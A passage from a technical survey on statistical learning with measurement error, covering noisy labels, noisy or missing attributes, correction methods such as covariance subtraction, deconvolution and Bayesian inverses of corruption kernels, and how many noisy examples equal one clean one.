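Zero-mean noise in a numerical label does not have this effect. If the clinic records Y + V, where V is independent of X, the covariance is still β and the variance of the input is still 1, so the estimated slope is right on average and only becomes more variable. When V has the same variance as ε, the learner needs twice as many records for the same precision. A flipped binary label can't have zero-mean error, because a wrongly recorded 1 is always a 0, which is why random flips shrank the least-squares weights by a factor of 1−2ρ.

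Attribute error also does not bias the slope in simple regression if it is independent of the recorded value instead of the true one. This is called Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon exposure that gave people with missing measurements the average for their area. If those averages are exact and exposure varies equally within each area, the true value is the recorded value plus a deviation that is independent of it.

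The learner can correct for classical error by multiplying the estimated slope by a factor, here 1/0.8 = 1.25. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, estimated such factors from about 20,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study who returned for a second visit. The factor was about 1.25 for bone density in the heel, 1.08 for body mass index and 1.55 for a single reading of systolic blood pressure. The error in that blood pressure reading would shrink a slope to 65 percent of its true value. The visits were over four years apart on average, so some of the apparent error is real change. By their formula, measuring 78 people twice is enough to estimate a factor of 1.25 to within 10 percent.

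With several attributes, measurement error can distort the weights in any direction. *Random measurement error*, an article on cardiovascular risk factors, warns that such error can weaken an association, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged. Suppose two attributes have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first affects the label, with a weight of 1. If the first is measured with error variance 0.25 and the second without error, least squares gives them weights of 0.59 and 0.33. The second gets a large weight because it helps to predict the true value of the first.

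Classical measurement error weakens curved relations more than straight ones. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that it makes a curve look more like a line. If Y = X² and both X and U are normal, with the variances above, then E[Y|Z] = 0.64Z² + 0.2, so the coefficient on the squared term shrinks by a factor of 0.8², compared with 0.8 for a linear slope. In logistic regression, the factor of 0.8 is only approximate. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* cites Kuha's result that it is roughly right when the effect is modest or the error is small.

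### Subtracting the error covariance

For a fixed vector of weights w and a fixed clean example (x, y), averaging over the error gives

E(y − w·Z)² = (y − w·x)² + wᵀΣw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. The extra term is smaller for shorter weight vectors, which is another way to see why least squares shrinks the slope. Subtracting wᵀΣw gives a loss whose expectation equals the clean one, like the corrected losses for flipped labels.

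For centred data, this means subtracting Σ from the sample covariance matrix of the attributes before solving for the weights. With one attribute, the learner divides by 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 and recovers β. In the two-attribute example, subtracting 0.25 from the first attribute's variance recovers the weights 1 and 0.

Loh and Wainwright (2011), in *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data*, studied this correction when there may be more attributes than records. They assume that at most k of the p true weights are nonzero, and minimize

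½wᵀΓw − g·w + λ‖w‖₁.

Here Γ is the corrected covariance matrix, g is the average over records of the attributes times the label, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The last term, the lasso penalty, favours solutions with few nonzero weights.

The correction can make this objective non-convex. With 200 records and 512 attributes, the records do not vary in at least 312 independent directions. The sample variance is zero in those directions, so subtracting an error variance of 0.04 makes it −0.04. The quadratic term then falls without limit as the weights grow in those directions, much as corrected label losses could for very flexible models. Loh and Wainwright therefore also limit ‖w‖₁.

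Non-convex problems can have local minima far from the best solution, but here the sparsity of the true weights prevents that. The directions of negative curvature are spread over many attributes. Loh and Wainwright prove that, with high probability, the curvature is still positive in directions that involve few attributes, once the number of records n is at least of order k ln p. If the attributes are independent with variance σₓ², the errors have variance σᵤ² and ε has variance σ², the distance from the estimated weights to the true weights w* is at most a constant times

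((σᵤ + σ)/σₓ) · √(1 + σᵤ²/σₓ²) · ‖w*‖ · √(k ln p / n).

The bound depends on k, p and n in the same way as with clean attributes, and error in the attributes changes only the factor in front. For example, if σₓ = 1 and σ = 0.5, adding attribute error with σᵤ = 0.5 raises that factor from 0.5 to 1.12, so getting the same bound takes five times as many records.

This bound applies to every global minimum, so all of them lie close together. Projected gradient descent, a simple algorithm, can get near them. It repeatedly takes a step downhill and, if it has crossed the limit on ‖w‖₁, moves back to the nearest permitted point. Loh and Wainwright prove that the algorithm's distance from any global minimum shrinks geometrically until it is about as small as the statistical error. In their simulations, ten random starting points all led to the same solution.

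The method also handles values that are missing at random. If each value is independently missing with probability 0.3 and the learner fills the gaps with zeros, the product of two different attributes is kept with probability 0.49 and the square of one attribute with probability 0.7. The learner corrects the covariance matrix by dividing its off-diagonal entries by 0.49 and its diagonal entries by 0.7. This correction can also give the objective negative curvature. *Linear Shrinkage Convexification of Penalized Linear Regression With Missing Data* (2024) proposes a way to make the objective convex again.

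### Adding noise on purpose

If noisy inputs act like a penalty on large weights, a learner with clean inputs can add noise to get that penalty. Engineers had found that adding fresh random noise to a neural network's inputs on every pass through the data often improved its predictions on new cases. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained why. For a predictor f and independent noise of small variance v in each input, training with noise is approximately the same as minimizing

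E(f(X) − Y)² + v · E[Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²].

The second term penalizes predictors whose output changes steeply with their inputs, as a network's does when it fits individual data points. For a linear predictor, the formula is exact and this term is v‖w‖², the ridge regression penalty. With one attribute of variance 1 and v = 0.25, the penalty shrinks the slope to 0.8 of its true value, exactly as measurement error does.

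The proof expands f(x + u) in powers of the noise u. The first-order terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero. The second-order terms contain the squared slopes of f and the product of the prediction error f(x) − y and the curvature of f. At the minimum, f(x) is close to the average label at x, so this product averages to nearly zero. That step requires a flexible model and a large sample, and the whole approximation requires small noise. The same argument works for the logarithmic loss, but the penalty then gives more weight to slopes where the predicted probability is near 0 or 1.

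### Several noisy copies

The covariance correction requires Σ, which it may not be possible to determine from the records alone. For example, suppose all variables are normally distributed. In one case, the true slope is 1, X has variance 1, and the measurement error has variance 0.25. In another, the slope is 0.8, X has variance 1.25, there is no measurement error, and the variance of ε is larger by 0.2. Both cases produce the same distribution of records.

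Measuring each patient twice resolves the ambiguity, because differences between the two readings come only from the error. Loh and Wainwright estimate Σ from such differences, or from separate measurements of the error, and keep the same form of guarantee. With one attribute, the learner doesn't need to estimate Σ, because Cov(Z′, Y)/Cov(Z′, Z) = β when Z and Z′ are two readings with independent errors. Economists call Z′ an instrument.

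*Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (Cesa-Bianchi, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2010) uses repeated readings of each example without estimating the noise distribution. The learner works online, predicting one example at a time and updating its weights after each. An adversary may change the noise distribution between rounds, or even between readings of the same example, as long as the noise has mean zero and bounded variance.

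For squared loss, the learner needs the gradient 2(w·x − y)x. Replacing both occurrences of x with the same noisy reading Z adds a bias of 2Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the error, because the error is multiplied by itself. Using a different reading in each place, 2(w·Z − y)Z′, gives the right gradient on average, because the errors in Z and Z′ are independent and have mean zero. Gradient descent works with gradients that are correct on average, so two readings per example are enough.

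Other losses require multiplying the scores of more readings. For example, the product of the scores of three independent readings is an unbiased estimate of (w·x)³. If the derivative of the loss is an infinite power series, the learner picks one term at random, estimates it with the required number of readings, and divides by the probability of picking that term. If the term of degree N has probability 1/2^(N+1), the learner rarely needs many readings. Averaging readings until they are nearly exact would require more readings as the noise variance grows.

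Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the learner's expected total loss on the clean examples exceeds that of the best fixed predictor by at most a constant times √T, so the bound on the average excess per example falls as 1/√T. The result covers kernel methods, which fit linear rules to transformed attributes. It also covers a smoothed version of the hinge loss, but not the hinge loss itself, whose derivative is discontinuous.

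For practically any loss bounded below, they prove that no learner can guarantee an average excess that goes to zero when each example has only one reading and the noise distribution is unknown. The proof constructs a noisy world and a noise-free world that produce identical records. The result does not apply to linear losses. The unhinged loss, for example, depends on the data only through the average of yx, and zero-mean noise in x leaves that average unchanged.

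Sometimes the attributes themselves serve as repeated measurements. *Canonical correlation regression with noisy data* (2025) considers economic data in which many noisy series measure a few underlying factors. The learner extracts the factors and then regresses on them. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the error and concludes that the method is optimal in some of these settings.

### Estimating curves

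If E[Y|X=x] is a line, the learner only has to correct its slope, but if it can be any smooth curve, the learner also has to recover details that the error has blurred. The density of Z is the convolution of the densities of X and U, so the error spreads each true value over a range of recorded values. Recovering the density of X from that of Z is called deconvolution.

The calculation is simplest with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of U, φ_U(t) = E[e^(itU)], is the factor by which the error scales a wave of frequency t. Because the error is independent of X, φ_Z(t) = φ_X(t)·φ_U(t), just as attribute flips multiplied each Fourier coefficient of a Boolean rule by a shrinking factor. A learner that knows the error distribution can divide by φ_U(t) to estimate both the density of X and the product of that density and the curve. Dividing the estimated product by the estimated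 density gives an estimate of the curve.

Division also magnifies sampling error, and the amount depends on the shape of the error distribution. For two distributions with variance 0.25, the magnification is:

| Frequency t | Double-exponential error | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 90 |
| 12 | 19 | 66 million |

Fan and Truong (1993), in *Nonparametric Regression with Errors in Variables*, proved that the best possible rate of convergence depends on how fast φ_U, the characteristic function of the measurement error, decays. If φ_U falls like a power of t, as it does for double-exponential error, the error distribution is "ordinary smooth" and the estimate converges at a polynomial rate. If φ_U falls exponentially, as it does for Gaussian error, the distribution is "supersmooth" and the rate is only logarithmic. Fan found the same pattern in density estimation,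 which also becomes harder as the error distribution becomes smoother.

The logarithm comes from dividing by φ_U(t). With n records, the sampling error in φ_Z(t) is about 1/√n, and in the Gaussian example the division multiplies it by e^(t²/8). Sampling error therefore overwhelms the signal at frequencies above about 2√(ln n). For 10,000 records, this limit is about 6, and doubling it would take 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, records. *Gaussian Processes with Errors in Variables* (2019) calls estimators with this rate highly inefficient in practice when there are no repeated measurements.

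The problem is much easier if test inputs are noisier than training inputs. Carroll and colleagues consider training data from several laboratories, with predictions needed at another. If training errors are normal with variance 0.1 and test errors are normal with variance 0.25, the learner has to add normal error with variance 0.15 instead of removing any, and it can do this by averaging over the training records. Its estimation error falls like 1/√n, the same rate as for estimating a single number. The learner still has to know or estimate the distribution of the test errors, since otherwise the best prediction is not identifiable.

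### Classification with noisy inputs

Measurement error can also move the boundary between two classes. Suppose a blood value is normally distributed around zero in both healthy and sick patients, with variance 0.25 in the healthy and 4 in the sick, and the two groups are equally common. The best rule on clean values predicts "sick" when the value is more than 0.86 from zero. Measurement error with variance 0.25 moves the best cutoff on the recorded values to 1.10. ERM on noisy records finds this cutoff, and applying it to clean values raises the error there from 20.9 to 22.3 percent.

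Iacovissi and colleagues give a general reason why attribute noise is harder to correct than label noise. Label noise is equivalent to a change in the loss function alone, while attribute noise also changes the set of available classifiers. For example, suppose a classifier predicts "positive" whenever a reading is above zero, and the readings have normal error with variance 0.25. A patient whose true value is 0.5 is then predicted positive only 84 percent of the time. The probability of a positive prediction rises gradually with the true value instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at zero.

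Loustau and Marteau (2012), in *Minimax fast rates for discriminant analysis with errors in variables*, correct ERM by deconvolution. Instead of counting misclassified records, they sum a function of each noisy record. Averaged over the measurement error, this sum approximates the number of misclassified clean records. The approximation's bandwidth sets how much fine detail the learner tries to recover. A smaller bandwidth reduces the bias but makes the corrected counts vary more.

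They assume that the error distribution is known and ordinary smooth, with independent errors in the d attributes. Let bᵢ be the power at which the characteristic function of the i-th error decays, s the smoothness of the difference between the two class densities, and a a margin parameter that is larger when fewer cases lie near the boundary. If each class has at least n records, the excess risk on clean inputs falls like

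n^(−s(a+1)/(s(a+2) + d + 2Σbᵢ)).

With clean training data, the formula is the same but without 2Σbᵢ. They prove that no method can do better when a is at most 1, and conjecture the same for larger a.

The extra term grows with every noisy attribute. When s = 2, a = 1 and the errors are double-exponential (bᵢ = 2), halving the excess risk with one attribute takes 6.7 times as many records, compared with 3.4 times for clean data. With ten attributes, it takes about 16,000 times as many, compared with 16 for clean data. Loustau and Marteau leave out Gaussian errors, which they note would lead to slow rates.

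### Noisy or missing values at test time

Much of the theory from 2025 and 2026 concerns attributes that are still imperfect at prediction time. In *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features* (2025), the learner can pay for more precise measurements, so it has to weigh their price against better predictions. *Beyond Second-Order Information* (2026) studies the same problem for logistic regression. It points out that the best weights for noisy attributes may differ from the weights that generated the labels, as in the linear example, where the two were 0.8 and 1.

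*Semi-Supervised Learning with Noisy Proxy Covariates* (2026) adds unlabeled records. In one case it considers, the attribute is a probability distribution, such as that of a patient's blood pressure over a month, and the learner has only a few readings from it. According to the paper, learning arbitrary curves is still challenging when the error mechanism is unknown.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) distinguishes two targets for prediction when values are missing. The first is the probability of the outcome given the observed attributes. The second also uses the fact that certain values are missing, since this can be informative. For instance, if doctors order a blood test only for patients who look ill, a missing result suggests better health. Several methods estimate the second target consistently whatever causes the missingness. Estimating the first generally requires that, given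 the observed data, the probability that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. But a predictor that relies on missingness may fail at a hospital that tests everyone, so the paper recommends choosing the target according to how likely the pattern of missingness is to change. It does not measure how much such a change would worsen predictions.

Imputation, which fills in missing values, can create a shift of its own. If a clinic tests older patients more often, an imputation model is trained mostly on their results but must also work for younger patients. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) corrects for this with importance weights, assuming that whether a value is missing depends only on the observed data. In simulations, the weights reduced root-mean-square error by an average of 3 percent compared with the same methods without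 weights.

Better imputation does not always improve predictions. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter* (2026) finds that task-aware imputation, which fills in missing values with the prediction task in mind, is not always worthwhile but becomes critical when the missingness is intrinsically hard to handle or the distribution shifts between training and use.

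## The cases compared: what each kind of noise costs and what it takes to undo it

The sample sizes in the table come from different learning problems, such as conjunctions and parities, so they show how the number of examples needed grows in each case, but not which kind of noise is worst overall.

| Noise | Is the clean Bayes classifier still best on noisy data? | What the learner must know | Highest tolerable noise | Examples needed | Computation |
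|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, one flip rate ρ | Yes | That ρ is below ½ | Below ½ | Grow as 1/(1−2ρ)² | Efficient for most standard classes, but apparently not for parities |
| Labels, one rate per class, known | Often not, if the rates differ | Both rates | Rates add up to less than 1 | Grow as 1/(1−ρ₊−ρ₋)² | Little extra with the logistic loss |
| Labels, one rate per class, unknown | Often not, if the rates differ | A further fact, such as that anchor points exist, or repeated labels | Rates add up to less than 1 | As above, plus estimating the rates, which can be arbitrarily slow | Adds an estimation step |
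| Labels, rate varies with x | Yes, if both classes have the same rate at each x | That this holds and rates stay below ½ | Below ½ at each x | Grow as 1/(1−2ρ_b)² if no rate exceeds ρ_b | For linear classifiers, probably no efficient way to reach the lowest error |
| Yes-or-no attributes, one rate p | Not always | That all rates are equal | Below ½ | For conjunctions, grow as 1/(1−2p)² | Efficient for conjunctions |
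| Yes-or-no attributes, unequal unknown rates | Not always | The rates, or a few clean examples | At most 2ε for an error of ε | No number is enough above that limit | Not the obstacle |
| Yes-or-no attributes, uniform inputs | Not always | The noise distribution | Any rate but ½, if flips are independent | For a parity on k attributes, grow as 1/(1−2p)^(2k) | Efficient for rules with few large Fourier coefficients |
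| Numerical attributes | Not always | The error distribution, or repeated readings | No fixed limit | A constant factor for lines, up to exponentially many for curves | Gradient descent works for sparse linear rules |

In most rows, missing knowledge does more damage than a shortage of data. The knowledge a learner needs also depends on its goal. Under class-dependent flips, it can optimize balanced error or AUC without knowing the flip rates. Menon and colleagues note that a learner that knows the rates can also do well on other measures, such as the F-score.

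### Noise as a change of objective

Iacovissi and colleagues compare kinds of noise by turning each noisy problem into a clean one with a different objective. Take a classifier h, a bounded loss ℓ and a corruption kernel κ. The noisy risk is the average of ℓ(h(x′), y′) over noisy examples. Every noisy example comes from a clean one, so we can take this average in two stages, first over the noisy versions of one clean example and then over the clean examples:

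Σ P̃(x′, y′) ℓ(h(x′), y′) = Σ P(x, y) [Σ κ(x′, y′ | x, y) ℓ(h(x′), y′)].

The expression in brackets is the new objective. The two sides are equal for every h, so they have the same minimum and the same minimizers in any class of classifiers. Iacovissi and colleagues use "Bayes risk" for the lowest risk within the learner's class, so in their terms the two Bayes risks are equal.

In the earlier hospital ward example, the true rule is "fever and cough". The table gives the new objective for that rule when noise flips 20 percent of labels, 10 percent of each symptom's values, or both independently. The last row gives the average for the wrong rule, "fever".

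| True symptoms | Share of patients | Clean | Label noise | Attribute noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough (virus) | 80% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.314 |
| Fever only | 5% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.254 |
| Cough only | 5% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.254 |
| Neither | 10% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.206 |
| Average for "fever and cough" | | 0 | 0.200 | 0.162 | 0.297 |
| Average for "fever" | | 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.140 | 0.284 |

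Label noise changes the loss but not the prediction h(x). Under this noise, a correct prediction has an expected loss of 0.2 and an incorrect one 0.8, so the true rule still has the lowest expected loss.

Attribute noise leaves the labels unchanged but corrupts the symptoms to which the rule is applied. Applying a rule to noisy symptoms is equivalent to applying a randomized rule to clean ones. "Fever and cough" becomes a rule that recognizes a virus patient with probability 0.81, while "fever" becomes one that does so with probability 0.9. The learner has to choose from a class of randomized rules that no longer contains the true rule, and "fever" performs better than "fever and cough".

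When both kinds of noise are present, the attribute errors randomize the prediction and the label errors change its expected loss. For a virus patient, the objective is 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.314. The label flips reduce the wrong rule's lead from 2.2 to 1.3 percentage points but do not remove it.

The same method explains why unequal flip rates reversed the ranking of two rules at the flu clinic. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the expected loss for a true flu patient is 0.3 if the rule predicts "flu" and 0.7 if it predicts "no flu", a difference of 0.4. For a patient without flu, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. ERM on these labels therefore weights a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed case, so it ranks the stricter rule higher.

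With the 0–1 loss, we can describe attribute noise as a change in the class of classifiers alone. With other losses, we generally cannot separate the change in the class from the change in the loss. Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 chance of flu when the record shows a fever and 0.1 when it does not, and the clinic records a true fever correctly 90 percent of the time. For a patient with a fever, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.325 if the patient has flu and 2.083 if not. A prediction of 0.72 would give the first loss and 0.88 would give the second, so no single prediction reproduces the new objective.

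The equality holds for every one-step kernel. If the flip rate depends on x, the new loss takes x as an extra input. If the attribute errors depend on the label, the randomization also depends on the label. A kernel can even redraw the attributes from the label alone, ignoring the patient's symptoms. The new objective then doesn't measure how well h does on that patient.

Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that more complex corruptions are more harmful, but they caution that their hierarchy ranks kernels only by structure. This caution is necessary because a kernel that flips 1 percent of labels, at rates that vary with x, is more complex than one that flips 49 percent of labels, but far less harmful.

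### Reversing the noise with Bayes' rule

To correct for noise, Iacovissi and colleagues run the kernel backwards. For a noisy record z′, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from the clean example z:

κ†(z | z′) = P(z) κ(z′ | z) / P̃(z′).

This is the Bayesian inverse of κ. The corrected loss for a record is the original loss averaged over the clean examples that could have produced that record. Its expectation on noisy data equals the clean risk for every classifier.

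The backward correction for label noise has the same property, but it uses the ordinary matrix inverse, which depends only on the flip rates and can produce negative losses. A Bayesian inverse contains only probabilities, so it never turns a positive loss negative. It also exists for every kernel, including one that flips half of all labels. But in that case the recorded label is uninformative and Bayes' rule returns η(x), so all the information in the corrected loss comes from the clean distribution that the learner must supply.

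The dependence on P is a problem at lower flip rates too. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a positive record at the flu clinic is correct with probability 0.42/0.46 = 91 percent for a patient with fever and no cough, but only 0.14/0.22 = 64 percent for a patient with cough and no fever. So the inverse depends on x, even though the flip rates do not. Computing it requires η(x), and a learner who knows η(x) can already compute the best classifier.

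For simple label noise, Iacovissi and colleagues write the inverse as a matrix that depends only on the labels. This matrix is correct when every patient has the same chance of flu, but not in general. At the clinic, it would give every positive record a 77 percent probability of being correct and every negative record a 14 percent probability of being a missed case. It would imply that 43 percent of patients with fever and no cough have flu, when the true figure is 60 percent, so the learner would wrongly predict "no flu" for them. The learner needs an inverse that also depends on x, which their theorem on label noise allows.

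Attribute noise requires what they call a generalized loss. The learner averages over the attributes a patient might really have:

ℓ̃(h, x′, y) = Σ κ†(x | x′, y) ℓ(h(x), y), summed over x.

The corrected loss depends on the classifier's predictions at other attribute values as well as at the recorded x′. For example, one patient on the ward doesn't have the virus, and their record shows only a fever. The probability is 81 percent that the patient really has only a fever, 18 percent that they have neither symptom, and 1 percent that they have only a cough. The rule "fever" therefore has a corrected loss of 0.81 on this record, and the true rule has a corrected loss of zero. Averaged over all records, the corrected risk is 0.05 for "fever" and 0 for the true rule, the same as their clean risks.

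An ordinary loss cannot always do this. Iacovissi and colleagues give the example of a small neural network that outputs the same prediction throughout a region of attribute space. An ordinary loss depends only on the prediction and the label, so it has the same value for all records in the region with the same label, even though the network's predictions at their true attributes may differ.

They state a similar correction for attribute and label noise together, assuming that the class contains a classifier with the lowest risk and that the Bayesian inverse is a one-step kernel. The second assumption is very restrictive, because it requires the true attributes and the true label to be independent given the corrupted record. Suppose independent kernels corrupt the attributes and the label, and every possible error has positive probability. The inverse is then proportional to P(x, y) times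 one factor for x and another for y. It factors into a part for x and a part for y only if X and Y are independent in the clean distribution, in which case the attributes don't help predict the label.

On the ward with both kinds of noise, a record that shows only a fever and a positive label has an 85 percent probability of belonging to a virus patient who has both symptoms. Otherwise it belongs to someone without the virus, who cannot have both symptoms. An inverse that treated symptoms and virus as independent would give a probability of nearly 13 percent to patients with both symptoms but no virus, though the ward has no such patients. The learner can still preserve the clean risk by averaging the loss over the joint distribution of x and y given the record, but this is not the formula in the theorem.

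Iacovissi and colleagues do not present their corrections as a practical tool. A learner can make the Bayesian inverse usable by estimating it from an audited sample that has both clean and noisy versions of the data. For label noise with known rates, the learner can also start with a guess at η, compute the inverse, refit the model and repeat. This is the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm, and with the logarithmic loss it minimizes the same objective as the forward correction.

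The ordinary inverse is often simpler, even for attributes, although van Rooyen and Williamson apply it only to labels. For flipped symptoms, it is the same matrix inversion that recovered the true frequency of "fever and cough" on the ward. The learner needs the flip rate but not P. However, the variance grows quickly with the number of attributes.

### What a noisy label is worth

The equalities describe how noise changes a problem, but they do not measure how much information is lost. Measuring that loss starts with the data processing inequality, which implies that further random processing of an observation can never lower the best achievable risk. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) uses this inequality to place the risk from any observation between the risk when the unknown quantity is known exactly and the risk when nothing is known about it.

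*On Experiments* (2025) shows that, under logarithmic loss, an observation lowers the risk by exactly its mutual information with the unknown quantity. A label that is equally likely to be positive or negative carries one bit. If it is flipped at random with probability 20 percent, the recorded label carries only 0.28 bits about the true one. This figure applies to guessing a single label, whereas a learner has to combine many labels to find a rule.

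van Rooyen and Williamson bound the cost for a learner from above and below. They concentrate on problems with the slow rate, where the excess risk falls like 1/√n with n examples. For a finite class H and the corrected loss, the expected excess risk is at most

B√(2 ln|H| / n),

where B is the largest absolute value of the corrected loss. For the 0–1 loss and equal flip rates ρ, B is (1−ρ)/(1−2ρ). At ρ = 0.2 it is 1.33, compared with 1 for clean labels. Matching the clean bound therefore takes 1.33² = 1.78 times as many examples.

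The lower bound uses Le Cam's method, which generalizes the earlier arguments about two worlds that a learner cannot tell apart. The contraction coefficient limits how much of the difference between the two worlds remains after the noise. For total variation distance and random label flips, it is the familiar factor 1−2ρ. Van Rooyen and Williamson infer that a clean lower bound of C/√n, with C constant, becomes C/√((1−2ρ)n). At ρ = 0.2, matching the clean bound therefore takes at least 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many examples.

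It thus seems to take between 1.67 and 1.78 noisy examples to match one clean one. van Rooyen and Williamson report that their bounds on the risk differ by at most about 3 percent for flip rates up to 20 percent. For losses in general the gap can be larger, and they did not know which of the two bounds caused it. But for random flips at the slow rate, both 1.67 and 1.78 are too low.

The first is too low because B depends on how we write the loss. Subtracting one half from the 0–1 loss leaves every classifier's excess risk unchanged but halves the clean B from 1 to 0.5. The corrected loss then has B = 0.5/(1−2ρ), so the ratio is 1/(1−2ρ) instead of (1−ρ)/(1−2ρ). At ρ = 0.2, the square of this ratio is 2.78. The key step, in the appendix to their paper, is that the corrected 0–1 loss is a shifted and rescaled 0–1 loss.

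The second is too low because 1−2ρ is a loose coefficient. The total variation distance between two samples of n examples is usually bounded by n times the distance for one example, which is too loose to give the slow rate. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence adds up exactly over independent examples and gives the right rate. Squared Hellinger distance has a similar property, which *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification* (2018) uses for its lower bound. The total variation coefficient is also valid for these two measures, but according to *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021), it is only an upper bound on their own coefficients, which may be smaller.

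For random flips, the KL coefficient is (1−2ρ)². Suppose one candidate distribution gives a patient a 60 percent chance of flu and another 40 percent. Flipping 20 percent of labels changes these chances to 56 and 44 percent. This multiplies the total variation distance by 0.6, from 0.20 to 0.12, and the KL divergence by about 0.36, from 0.081 to 0.029. When no exact formula is available, a bound can help. *Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018) cites a theorem that squared Hellinger distance determines the KL coefficient of any binary-input channel to within a factor of two.

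With the sharper coefficient, the lower bound also requires 1/0.36 = 2.78 times as many examples. The two bounds now depend on the flip rate in the same way, so at the slow rate one clean example is worth about 2.8 examples at a 20 percent flip rate. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) also derives minimax bounds from contraction coefficients, for a wider range of divergences.

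Unequal flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1 cost less than the fourfold increase in sample size that the range of the corrected loss suggested. For patients with η near one half, a direct comparison of the information in clean and noisy labels gives a factor of

(1 − (ρ₊−ρ₋)²) / (1−ρ₊−ρ₋)²,

or 2.67. This is slightly less than the 2.78 for two equal rates of 0.2. Scott and Zhang prefer balanced noise because their bound uses the maximum slope of the corrected loss. For these patients, that preference comes from the bound and not from the data.

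The contraction coefficients describe the label map alone. The full kernel has a coefficient of 1 because it also copies the attributes unchanged. For example, if one candidate distribution contained only patients with fever and the other only patients without, flipping labels would not bring the two any closer. The smaller coefficients apply only to pairs of distributions with the same P(X). Such pairs are enough for the lower bound here, because two hard classification problems can share P(X) and differ only in η.

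A clean label is more useful when a fixed rule in the class determines every true label, because one clean example on which two rules disagree is enough to eliminate one of them. If labels are flipped at random with rate ρ, telling the two rules apart with high confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2√(ρ(1−ρ))) times as many examples, or 5 times as many when ρ = 0.2.

No single coefficient can measure the harm from attribute noise, because the harm depends on which rules the learner has to distinguish. With 100 yes-or-no attributes and a flip rate of 0.1, two patients who differ in every attribute remain easy to tell apart, so the coefficient is almost 1. But under uniform inputs, the same noise almost erases the signal of a parity on 50 attributes.

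### Buying data

van Rooyen and Williamson turn each bound into a rule for spending a budget. The upper bound favours the data with the lowest price times B², and the lower bound favours the data with the highest contraction coefficient per dollar. Suppose a clean label costs $1 and a label with a 20 percent flip rate costs 50 cents. Both rules recommend the noisy labels. But $1,000 buys either 1,000 clean labels or 2,000 noisy ones, which are worth only 0.36 × 2,000 = 720 clean ones at the slow rate. The noisy labels are a good buy only below 36 cents.

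The relative difference is greatest for very noisy data. Suppose a learner has 1,000 clean examples, 2,000 with a flip rate of 20 percent and 10,000 with a flip rate of 45 percent. Weighted by the total variation coefficient, they count as 1,000 + 1,200 + 1,000 = 3,200 clean examples. Weighted by its square, they count as 1,000 + 720 + 100 = 1,820. Scott and Zhang's bound implies the same 1,820 when the learner weights the three sources optimally.

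Total variation also doesn't distinguish wrong labels from missing ones. Its coefficient is 0.6 both when 40 percent of labels are missing at random and when 20 percent are flipped. But a learner can discard the unlabeled examples and keep 60 clean ones out of every 100, whereas 100 examples with 20 percent flips are worth only 36 clean examples.

A buyer can also pay for several labels on the same patient. If three independent labels each have a 20 percent chance of error, their majority is wrong 10.4 percent of the time and is worth (1 − 0.208)² = 0.63 clean examples. One label on each of three different patients is worth 1.08 clean examples in total. Labelling new patients is therefore better than relabelling old ones when unlabelled records are cheap and the flip rate is the same for every patient.
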